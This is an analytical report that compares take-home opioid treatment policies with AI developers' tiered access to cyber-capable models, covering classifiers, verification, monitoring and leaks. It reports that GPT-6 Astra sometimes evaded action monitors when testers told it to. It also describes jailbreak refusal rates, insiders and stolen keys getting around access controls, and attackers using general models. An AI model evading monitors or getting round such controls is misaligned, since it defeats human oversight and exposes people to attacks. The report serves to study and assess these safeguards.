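Take-home doses may have contributed little to the jump. Clinics needed several weeks to change their practice, and other overdose deaths rose sharply at the same time. Merrill's *Relaxed Federal Methadone Take-home Policy Not Associated With Methadone-related Deaths* summarises a national study in which deaths from other drugs increased significantly both before and after March 2020, while methadone deaths did not.

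However, Harris, Long and colleagues (2025) question whether other overdose deaths are a fair comparison in *Methadone-involved overdose deaths in urban and rural communities*. Methadone-involved deaths and other overdose deaths had not followed similar trends before the policy changed, so there is no particular reason to think they would have afterwards.

Their own figures contain a more useful clue. They cover six types of county for the 27 months before the change and the 27 months after it. Added together, they give the following totals.

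| Methadone deaths | 27 months before | 27 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Also involving fentanyl or a similar drug | 2,168 | 4,004 |
| Not involving fentanyl or a similar drug | 4,338 | 4,085 |
| Total | 6,506 | 8,089 |

Methadone deaths rose by 24%, but all of the increase was among people who had also taken fentanyl or a similar synthetic opioid. Deaths from methadone without fentanyl fell slightly. If larger supplies had led many people to overdose on methadone, those deaths should have risen. The spread of fentanyl therefore better explains most of the rise, although take-home methadone could have contributed to some of the mixed overdoses.

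Harris and colleagues also found that, after the initial jump, the monthly trend improved in big cities but worsened in counties centred on small towns. The increase in deaths in those counties was small, from 419 before the change to 456 in the 27 months after it, and was scattered across 44 states. In a comparison of six types of county, one could look bad by chance. But rural patients often live far from a clinic, so they may have had less help when something went wrong.

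Ohio, Indiana and Florida adopted the looser rules and later dropped them, which made a better comparison possible. *U.S. states opting out of expanded methadone take-home policies and associated mortality* (Roy, Buonora and colleagues, 2025) compared these three states with 16 that kept the looser rules. If take-home methadone were causing many deaths, death rates in the three states should have fallen relative to the others after the change, but they did not. After adjustment for other overdose deaths, the estimated difference was 0.01 deaths per 100,000 people per quarter, with a margin of error of about 0.12 in either direction.

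That margin is large relative to the national methadone death rate, which was only about 0.3 per 100,000 per quarter, going by the totals above. The study could therefore have missed a change of around 40%. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have been able to detect small increases. Their study ruled out a disastrous rise in deaths, but it didn't prove the policy safe.

Other studies have mostly had similar results. Roy and colleagues cite *Methadone Take-Home Policies and Associated Mortality*, which compared states that allowed larger supplies with states that did not and found no link between the larger supplies and methadone deaths. An NYU overview lists nine studies of overdoses and hospital admissions, and seven found no significant increase in risk.

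The benefits are somewhat clearer. *The impact of relaxing restrictions on take-home doses during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of 40 studies, found that patients with take-home doses tended to stay in treatment longer, though doctors may have given more doses to patients who were likely to stay. A study of 21,297 patients in Ontario tried to correct for this by weighting patients so that those with and without larger supplies were similar. HCPLive's *Take-Home Opioid Agonist Therapy during Pandemic Lowered Treatment Interruption* reports that some groups with larger supplies were less likely to interrupt or leave treatment, and that overdoses did not increase significantly. Leaving treatment is dangerous, so better retention could offset some of the harm from diversion.

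### Take-home injections in Vancouver

The Swiss studies dealt almost entirely with tablets. A clinic in Vancouver went further and let patients take home syringes of diacetylmorphine or hydromorphone, another strong opioid. Patients injected their first dose of the day under supervision and then collected one or two more to use elsewhere. To qualify, they needed three to six months on a stable dose, regular attendance and no recent complications after injecting. The clinic treated about 110 people a week, and only 11 were receiving take-home injections when research on the programme began in 2021.

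Oviedo-Joekes, Dobischok and colleagues (2023) interviewed these patients in three rounds over 17 months for *Clients’ experiences on North America’s first take-home injectable opioid agonist treatment (iOAT)*. The patients valued the freedom to work day shifts, care for relatives or make plans without returning to the clinic twice more. They felt safe injecting at home, and some kept naloxone nearby or made sure someone else was present. None said they wanted to sell their doses, which they needed themselves. Several worried that another patient would sell a dose and ruin the programme for everyone.

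During a four-month suspension of the programme, patients lost daytime shifts and felt powerless, and some considered buying street drugs again. Taking away a convenient supply created its own risk, as it had in Basel.

These interviews are good evidence of what patients gain from take-home doses but poor evidence about diversion, because few people would tell a researcher linked to their clinic that they sold heroin. The participants were also unusually settled: they all had housing, and those with available records had been on injectable treatment for almost 11 years on average. The clinic had stopped one patient's take-home doses. His experience might have been the most informative, but he declined to be interviewed.

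Even so, other doctors could build on the programme. The University of British Columbia (2023) published what it described as the first guidance on prescribing and monitoring take-home injections.

### British Columbia returns to witnessed doses

British Columbia's prescribed alternatives programme, a much looser scheme in the same province, had problems. It supplies opioids, and in some cases stimulants or sedatives, to people at high risk of overdose so they do not have to rely on contaminated street drugs. It is separate from ordinary opioid treatment and from the Vancouver programme. During the pandemic, patients could take these drugs home.

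Reports that the drugs were reaching the black market led the government to restrict take-home doses in 2025. In February, the B.C. Ministry of Health's *Government provides update on pharmacy investigations, prescribed alternatives* (2025) announced action against diversion, and new patients had to take their doses in front of a health professional. The government extended this requirement to everyone in the programme from 30 December (Government of British Columbia, 2025). The health minister, Josie Osborne, called this a return to the pre-pandemic model (CKPG Today, *B.C. requires witness for those using supply drugs to stop diversion*, 2025). The rule does not apply to ordinary opioid treatment.

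Pharmacies were under suspicion as well as patients. Osborne said investigators had received allegations of illegal activity at roughly 60 of the province's more than 1,500 pharmacies, Pique Newsmagazine reported. The public drug plan paid pharmacies a fee each time they dispensed a drug and another for watching a patient take it. Some pharmacies had allegedly exploited these fees, and the government planned to change them to remove the incentive to offer patients kickbacks. Witnessed doses alone would not solve this problem, because a dishonest pharmacist could charge for watching a dose the patient never took.

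None of this shows how much of the supply was diverted or how many people were harmed as a result. The government acted on allegations and investigations, and still argued that the programme saves lives. When it stopped take-home doses for everyone, patients who had never sold anything lost them too, as the Vancouver patients had feared.

### Why the results differ

The results make more sense once one considers how much supervision there was to begin with and whom the researchers counted.

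| Place and period | Change in supervision | People counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel and Zurich, 2020–2021 | From 2 to 7 days of tablets for stable patients | Patients | Most managed well |
| Scotland and England, 1993–2008 | From almost none to widespread supervision early in treatment | Anyone who died with methadone in their body | Far fewer deaths per dose |
| Trials reviewed by Cochrane | Supervised against take-home doses | Patients | No clear difference |
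| England, 2020–2021 | From supervised doses to 1 or 2 weeks' supply for most patients | Anyone who died after using drugs | More methadone deaths, fewer heroin deaths |
| United States, 2020–2022 | From near-daily visits to as much as 14 or 28 days' supply | Anyone who died with methadone in their body | A rise at first, all of it in deaths that also involved fentanyl |

The amount of supervision left after a change probably matters more than whether the change loosened or tightened it. In 1993, Britain supervised almost no patients, even in their first weeks of treatment, when the danger was high. A Swiss patient who takes home a week's tablets has been in treatment for at least six months and still hears from the clinic twice a week. Loosening a very strict system for such patients could be fairly safe, even if ending supervision for everyone would be deadly.

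Diversion probably also varied with how patients were selected. Swiss and Vancouver doctors assessed patients one by one, whereas England moved most of its supervised patients to larger supplies within weeks. British Columbia's programme targeted people in the greatest danger from street drugs, many of whom probably also needed money urgently.

The drugs also differ. Patients lose little by drinking methadone at home, but some who prefer to inject diacetylmorphine will be tempted to dissolve and inject their tablets or trade them. Take-home syringes would avoid this problem but are riskier for the patient and anyone else who gets hold of them.

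The Swiss studies were too small to detect even a serious diversion problem. If take-home diacetylmorphine caused as many deaths per daily dose as methadone did in England before dosing was supervised, there would be 27 deaths per million daily doses. Sixty patients who took all their doses at home would use about 21,900 daily doses a year, which would mean 0.6 deaths a year among patients and everyone else combined. A clinic like the one in Basel would therefore quite likely have none in a given year. If 1,000 patients across Switzerland took all their doses at home, there would be about ten deaths a year. That would be a serious harm, but it could easily go unnoticed in a country that had 188 drug deaths in 2024.

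After fatal heroin overdoses, Swiss laboratories could test for the impurities found in street heroin, as the German trial did in urine samples. Comparing the results with the list of licensed patients could identify some of the people who died from another person's prescription.

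## How do AI developers tier access to dangerous capabilities?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has run a trusted access programme for cybersecurity since February 2026. Verified users get help with security work that its models refuse to do for everyone else. That spring, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave only about 40 organisations access to a model it considered too dangerous for wide release. In June, the US government decided who could use both companies' newest models.

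Swiss patients who earn take-home doses get more freedom and less supervision, but OpenAI's users mostly face more checks on who they are and how they protect their accounts as the company lets a model do more for them.

### Two layers of refusal

OpenAI restricts its models in two main ways. It trains them to refuse harmful requests, such as one to steal passwords. It also runs separate programs, called classifiers, that screen requests for signs of an attack and can block them or send them to a different model.

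An AI developer can switch off classifiers for individual accounts. Trained refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the model, so OpenAI trains a second version that refuses less and offers it only to approved users.

A test in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives an idea of how much each layer matters. The company asked its models for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login check or combining several exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests with all its safeguards on. With the relaxed safeguards that approved defenders get, it completed 2.0%, because the model itself still refused nearly everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

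These figures measure how often a model complies with a request, not whether the code it writes works. OpenAI also chose requests from the more dangerous kinds of security work, so the rise from 1.5% to 2.0% is weak evidence about routine defensive tasks, where relaxing the classifiers probably helps much more.

One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. A thief could use the cookies to get into someone's accounts, but a security team might use the tool to check whether its own laptops are vulnerable. GPT-5.6 Sol refused, with or without the classifiers. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for approved users, also refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote the tool.

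OpenAI can also give some users less access than the public gets. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts OpenAI considers high-risk than from ordinary users.

### Proving identity and purpose

OpenAI now offers its Trusted Access for Cyber programme under the name Daybreak. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, also covers attacks that the owner of a system has authorised, for instance when a bank hires people to try to break into its network.

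OpenAI's rules from November 2026 let individuals apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and protect their account with a physical security key, a small device for signing in. The secret on the key can't be copied to another device, and OpenAI turns off sign-in by password, email and text message, so a thief who has only the user's password can't get in. The key also makes casual sharing harder, although a user could still lend it or pass on the model's answers.

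OpenAI can learn who an applicant is from an identity check, but not what they intend to do. The request may not reveal their intent either. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants help finding vulnerabilities in "my code".

OpenAI therefore also asks about the applicant's purpose. It may ask what security work an organisation does, which defensive tasks it plans and which account it will use. It considers the risks and whether the applicant could help make other people's systems safer. Approved users must agree to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI can check an employer in advance, but it would be much harder to check permission for every system a user later targets, so it has to rely largely on the user's promise and its own monitoring.

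Organisations go through a separate review, and a large contract does not guarantee approval. Once OpenAI approves an organisation, an administrator chooses which employees and projects may use the relaxed safeguards. The standard safeguards still apply by default, and on the newer models users have to turn on the relaxed ones for the work that needs them.

OpenAI bars organisations from building Daybreak into products for their own customers. Otherwise, anyone who bought such a product could use capabilities meant only for people OpenAI had checked, which would be diversion on a large scale.

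### Monitoring and revocation

Approved users still face restrictions. When OpenAI relaxed its safeguards for verified defenders in May 2026, it continued to block requests to steal login details, deploy malware or attack other people's systems. Even Red users can have a request blocked if it looks dangerous or its purpose is too unclear.

OpenAI also watches for misuse after approval. It screens requests as they arrive and looks for abuse afterwards, and it now considers more context when monitoring high-risk users.

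With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began to monitor what the model does as well as what users ask. A security model can run commands by itself for hours, so it could attack the wrong system even if the user is honest. Classifiers read the model's reasoning and actions, and stop a task that seems to go beyond what the user authorised. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, though, so the net effect on safety is unclear.

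Users can lose access without misusing anything. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, they can lose Blue if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying key. They keep their ordinary account, but to get Blue back they have to fix the problem, prove their identity again and reapply, and OpenAI may still refuse. Support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. The lack of explanation makes the checks harder to game, but honest applicants may never learn what went wrong. OpenAI has also removed some users' access to Blue because of its own technical error.

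### From a pilot to specialised models

OpenAI launched the programme as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, which it described as its most capable reasoning model for cybersecurity. The company wanted defenders to benefit first because it expected many other developers to offer similar capabilities soon, including in open-weight models that nobody could supervise. Security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work.

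In April OpenAI announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions and some additional skills. The model could work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Defenders need this to study malware, whose makers rarely publish source code, but attackers can use it to look for flaws in commercial software.

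OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to the highest access tiers, starting with vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. The US government was not among the first users, though talks were under way.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, initially for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and shows how they differed. In one example, a user asked for working code to exploit a publicly known flaw. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered a tool to detect the flaw. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on.

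In another example, a user asked the model to run the exploit against a live website and execute a harmless command there. GPT-5.5 again offered a verified defender only a safer check. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tested it on a local server. The request, as OpenAI printed it, named a web address but included no proof that the user had permission to attack it. At this level, the people who approved the account, rather than the model, had largely decided whether to trust the user.

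OpenAI said that it designed GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. That made the restriction on access fragile, because anyone who could jailbreak GPT-5.5 would have got much the same help.

GPT-5.6-Cyber, which came out in August with the Blue and Red tiers, was different because OpenAI had also trained it to be better at certain attacks. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits but did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, partly because its reports were sometimes too short.

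OpenAI used the new model to look for flaws in real software. It found two in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages. An attacker could have combined them to get past one of V8's protections. OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix. The model also found over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an intruder more control over a computer. A list of these flaws would also be extremely valuable to a criminal, at least until the developers had fixed them all.

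### Forty organisations or thousands of defenders

Anthropic warned that its Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that a wide release would be too dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that Anthropic released it to about 40 organisations, whereas OpenAI planned to reach thousands of people. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity".

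Anthropic can get to know 40 organisations, watch their accounts closely and notice if one behaves strangely. Keeping the group small also leaves fewer accounts that someone could misuse or steal. If these organisations maintain software that millions of people use, their repairs protect even people who never use the model.

However, limiting access to a small group leaves out many people who need protection. A hospital or a town's water company may run old or unusual software that none of the chosen organisations will examine. OpenAI therefore wants to approve defenders through objective criteria and automated checks. It says it is neither practical nor appropriate for a company to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI also offers $1 billion in credits to defenders, which could help those that would struggle to pay.

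The better approach depends partly on how soon attackers will have similar tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a limited "defender's window" before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. If that window lasts only a few months, keeping the model from most defenders wastes time they need. If it lasts years, a narrow release could prevent many attacks, and the chosen organisations would have time to fix the most important software.

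It also depends on how well OpenAI can tell defenders from attackers. A check that wrongly approves one applicant in a thousand would probably admit no attackers to a group of 40 but about ten to a group of 10,000, and one might be enough to cause serious damage.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ less in practice than in their arguments. Both ended up with a more restricted product for many users and a less restricted one for a few. OpenAI has a wide lower tier, but it also released its most permissive models to small groups first. Anthropic later developed Fable 5, which it pitched as a safer version of its Mythos model and could therefore offer to more people.

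Some security experts doubt the danger is as great as either company suggests. They told Axios that many of the flaws AI tools find are not new or are hard to exploit. This objection was reasonable in April, but it is less convincing after OpenAI's discoveries in V8 and other widely used software.

### The government chooses the customers

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a way for the federal government to spend up to 30 days checking the most advanced AI systems for national security risks before their release. The order described developers' participation as voluntary, and officials had not yet worked out the details.

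The government's other actions that month gave developers less choice. Anthropic unveiled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and took both offline within days to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Nationality is a very crude basis for tiering access, because it excludes a foreign engineer who protects an American hospital but not an American criminal.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI said it was restricting GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use it, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI did not name them.

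The official reason was cybersecurity. Government officials had become more worried after Anthropic warned that Mythos could find flaws hackers might use against critical networks. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming everyone. Sacks said Amodei had in effect told Washington that Mythos was a cyber weapon, but admitted there was "some truth to it".

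OpenAI did not think GPT-5.6 Sol crossed the company's threshold for the most serious risk, and said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. But OpenAI acknowledged that combining the model with other tools could create risks nobody had foreseen. This is a good reason to release a model gradually, but a much weaker reason to have officials pick the customers, since they could not foresee those risks either.

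Critics objected to how the government made its decisions and to the evidence behind them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that political appointees were deciding company by company, with no law or oversight. Swiss officials also approve heroin patients one by one, but they apply published criteria. OpenAI said this kind of government approval should not become the long-term default.

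Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook's parent company, questioned whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous after reviewing an analysis of research on the model by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that he found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, the ban took a useful tool from defenders but did little to stop attackers, who could use those other models. Stamos works for an AI security company, so he may have an interest in keeping such models available, but researchers can check his argument by running the same tests on the other models.

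Bringing back Mythos 5 before Fable 5 looks odd, because Fable was supposed to be the safer of the two. The government may have cared more about the number of users than about the strength of the model. A few infrastructure companies with a powerful model may be easier to supervise than the general public with a weaker one.

The restrictions on particular models did not last. By August, business customers could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 if they accepted Anthropic's rules on storing data. By November, OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol among its models for general use.

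### GPT-6 Astra and the rules in late 2026

OpenAI rates the dangers of its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the highest level for cybersecurity, "Critical". A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal.

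In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

Astra also earned a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws in V8. OpenAI worried that some of these flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public more recently. Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and with much less output, which would make an attack cheaper. During this test, it also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers.

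For this test, Astra had Daybreak Blue's relaxed safeguards instead of the standard ones that ordinary users get, so the result gives an idea of what the standard safeguards block. However, writing an exploit in a test is only one part of attacking a real company.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and then, over the following days, to paying users and software developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work, then extend that access to Blue users. It also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests and left the rest for classifiers to catch, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

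OpenAI accepted that limiting access to Astra's cyber tools would also stop some legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement describes a model that finds and confirms exploitable flaws and stays within the limits that researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered the model to only a small number of approved customers because of the harm it could do if misused.

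The table gives OpenAI's rules as they stood in late November 2026.

| Access | Who qualifies | What OpenAI unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users of the models | General models, including Astra, with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and approved organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and older general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol |
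| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on general models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra; use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations that OpenAI has approved separately for this model | A specialised model, which they can reach only from internet addresses registered in advance |

OpenAI had still not extended the relaxed version of Astra to Blue users, though it said it was working on it. An independent security researcher with Blue access therefore had to choose between Astra with the same safeguards as everyone else and a weaker model that refused less, while a large company with Red access could use the relaxed version of Astra. This fell short of OpenAI's aim of serving defenders "large and small".

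The line between Blue and Red nevertheless has a sensible basis. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates below its Critical level, whereas only Red users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra, which reaches that level. Wrongly approving a Blue user should therefore do less damage than wrongly approving a Red user. But the models on the Blue list will probably become more capable, so OpenAI will have to keep deciding which ones belong there.

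### Requests the company cannot see

Much of this depends on OpenAI being able to see what users do. Some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep their requests or the model's answers, and its staff cannot read them. A bank or hospital may insist on this to protect confidential records. A security team may also want it, because an attacker could use a stolen list of unrepaired flaws in its network.

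Classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens, but until recently they could not connect it with earlier ones. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone might ask in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could be innocent, but together they look more like preparation for an attack.

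In April, OpenAI warned that customers might not be able to use its most permissive models with zero data retention. It was particularly concerned about people who reached its models through other companies' platforms, where it might know less about the user and the purpose of a request. By August, however, it was offering both Daybreak tiers through Amazon's cloud service (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026).

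Anthropic required business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it store their data for 30 days. It argued that this was essential for catching sophisticated attacks spread over many requests. It expected the requirement to be unpopular and said it could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not do the same.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presented an approach called Private Safety Processing. The customer's data stays on servers that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers in encrypted form, with the customer holding the keys. An automated system looks for suspicious patterns across related requests. If it finds one, OpenAI learns what kind of activity it was and how serious it was, but does not see the text. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to show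 OpenAI the conversation, for example to appeal.

This protects confidential information much better than storing it with the developer, but OpenAI's staff cannot check for themselves whether an alert is a false alarm. A customer can clear up a false alarm by sharing the conversation, but a dishonest one can refuse, and OpenAI then has to judge the case on little more than a label. Investigators who can read stored conversations may also notice a new kind of attack that the automated system was not built to recognise.

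By November, OpenAI required Private Safety Processing for any GPT-6 Cyber project with zero data retention. Customers could keep their requests private from OpenAI's staff, but they could no longer use the most dangerous model without some monitoring across requests. For the other tiers, zero data retention was still a separate arrangement, not part of Daybreak approval.

Anthropic also moved towards a compromise by announcing a system under which companies with a zero-retention policy would store the data on their own servers or with particular cloud providers. Until that was ready, eligible business customers could use Fable 5 without Anthropic keeping any data. Customer pressure, which Anthropic had predicted, may well have contributed.

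### Could the same tiers work for biology?

In biology too, a developer could base its refusals on the question and who is asking. It might explain to anyone how viruses reproduce, help only verified laboratories fix a virus culture that keeps failing, and refuse to help anyone make a virus spread more easily.

Evidence of a legitimate purpose would have to differ between cybersecurity and biology. A security engineer can show that an employer owns the network they want to test. A biologist would more likely need to show that they work on an approved project at a recognised laboratory with suitable safety facilities. A student or an independent researcher may be unable to show any of this, so strict checks would exclude some harmless people.

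Mistakes with biology models could also be much harder to correct. If someone misuses a cybersecurity model, the victim can often repair the software within days. Developing a new vaccine takes far longer, and a virus can keep spreading until then. Monitoring conversations also helps less, because the dangerous work happens afterward in a laboratory. These are reasons to keep the highest biology tier very small, even if thousands of people can safely have access to the cybersecurity equivalent.

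A more ambitious approach is to try to train the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in one part of the network, which can be removed without damaging the rest. Verified laboratories would get the complete model and everyone else would get it without that part. A clever prompt can get around a model's refusals, but it can't easily restore knowledge the model doesn't have. A developer could even release the reduced version as an open-weight model, which classifiers and account checks can't protect once people have downloaded it.

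Dangerous biology overlaps with ordinary biology, so removing too much makes the public model worse at medicine. If the developer removes too little, a determined user may be able to work out the rest or train the model on the missing material.

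## Has tiered access to AI reduced misuse or added to it?

It is too early to tell whether tiered access has reduced AI misuse overall. No developer seems to have published how often verified and unverified users misuse its models, and nobody has compared similar people with and without the extra access. Most of the evidence comes from developers, who choose which cases to publish. Outsiders gained access to one restricted model on the day its developer announced it. Attackers have done serious damage with models that anyone could buy, but defenders have used a restricted model to repair hundreds of software flaws.

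### The Mythos leak

Anthropic intended only about 40 organisations to use Mythos Preview. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. They got in partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor.

The evidence for the leak is fairly good. Bloomberg had an anonymous source and documents, and SiliconANGLE (2026) also mentions screenshots and a live demonstration. The next day Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no sign that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*.

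No harm is known to have followed. Bloomberg's source said the group was not using Mythos for cybersecurity, but someone close to the group would have a reason to say that. The length of the access is also worrying. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune two days after the Bloomberg story, says the group reportedly still had access. A small release should be easier to monitor, but the leak came through a supplier, not one of the 40 organisations that Anthropic had carefully chosen.

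David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people inside those organisations probably had access. A rough calculation supports him. If 100 people at each of 40 organisations can use the model, and each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing on access in a year, the chance that none of the 4,000 does so is 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%. With only 40 people, it would be about 96%. The risk of a leak therefore depends on the number of people with access, which was much larger than the number of organisations.

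Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model if a random online forum could get it. That is a guess, because the forum group had an insider among its members and a foreign intelligence service may or may not have had one too.

### Stolen accounts

Criminals also steal access from ordinary customers. Programs connect to an AI model using an API key, a long password whose owner is billed for its use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026, describes several thefts of Anthropic customers' keys. An attacker used one stolen key for about three weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys.

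Someone who steals a key can use computing power that the rightful owner pays for, and the developer's records attribute that use to the owner. If the owner were a verified security company, the thief might also get the relaxed safeguards granted to the company. Attack requests from the account would also look less suspicious, because the developer expects the company to send them.

Some criminals are looking for restricted models. One Russian-speaking attacker, who used to break into hotel booking companies and demand payment, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen methods, and all of them failed. Anthropic reports that other groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes.

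This persistent outsider failed, whereas the forum group, which included a contractor, had succeeded. These are only two cases, but they fit a warning about biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) warns that insiders can get around verification, authorisation and monitoring, so safeguards in the model do less to stop them.

### Abuse by verified users

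There seems to be no public case of a verified user deliberately misusing OpenAI's Daybreak programme. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety document for the model, lists stolen trusted accounts and use outside the approved purpose among the dangers OpenAI plans for. But OpenAI does not appear to have published how often either happens. OpenAI says existing individual users had until 1 October 2026, nearly eight months after the programme began, to add a physical security key. Some verified accounts may have been easier to steal before then.

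Even if a complete record showed no incidents among 3,000 verified users, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, by the rule of thumb applied earlier to the Basel patients. At that rate, 10,000 users would include about ten offenders, and in cybersecurity a single offender can do a lot of damage.

Verified users also have a financial incentive to sell the flaws they find. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) notes that in 2024 a broker was reportedly offering $5 million to $7 million for a working, previously unknown attack on iPhones. A researcher could find the flaw behind such an attack through permitted work and then sell it, and the developer, who sees only the research, would not see the sale.

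The one published case of misuse involving Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models was illicit distillation, which means training another model on the answers of a stronger one. This is also a form of diversion, because some of the capability ends up in a model that Anthropic does not control.

### Damage done with ordinary models

In all the other cases that Anthropic reported for those months, the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, the models on general sale. They did not need a restricted model to cause serious harm:

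- Hackers whom Anthropic linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents rebuilt their malware automatically whenever security software detected it.
- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work.
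- A Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. In one month, their automated search of network equipment turned up more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws that the maker does not yet know about.

Anthropic says that safeguards on Fable and Mythos greatly reduce the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, which may be why it found so little misuse of them. But these models also had far fewer users, and Fable 5 was available for only part of the period. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know how many people used each model, for how long, and how good Anthropic was at detecting misuse.

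The other available figures have the same problem. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but the rate of misuse can't be calculated without knowing the total number of accounts and how many attackers Anthropic missed. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes bans on accounts that probably belonged to Russian-speaking criminals developing malware. The bans show that criminals try to use ordinary models, but not how many do or how much the models helped.

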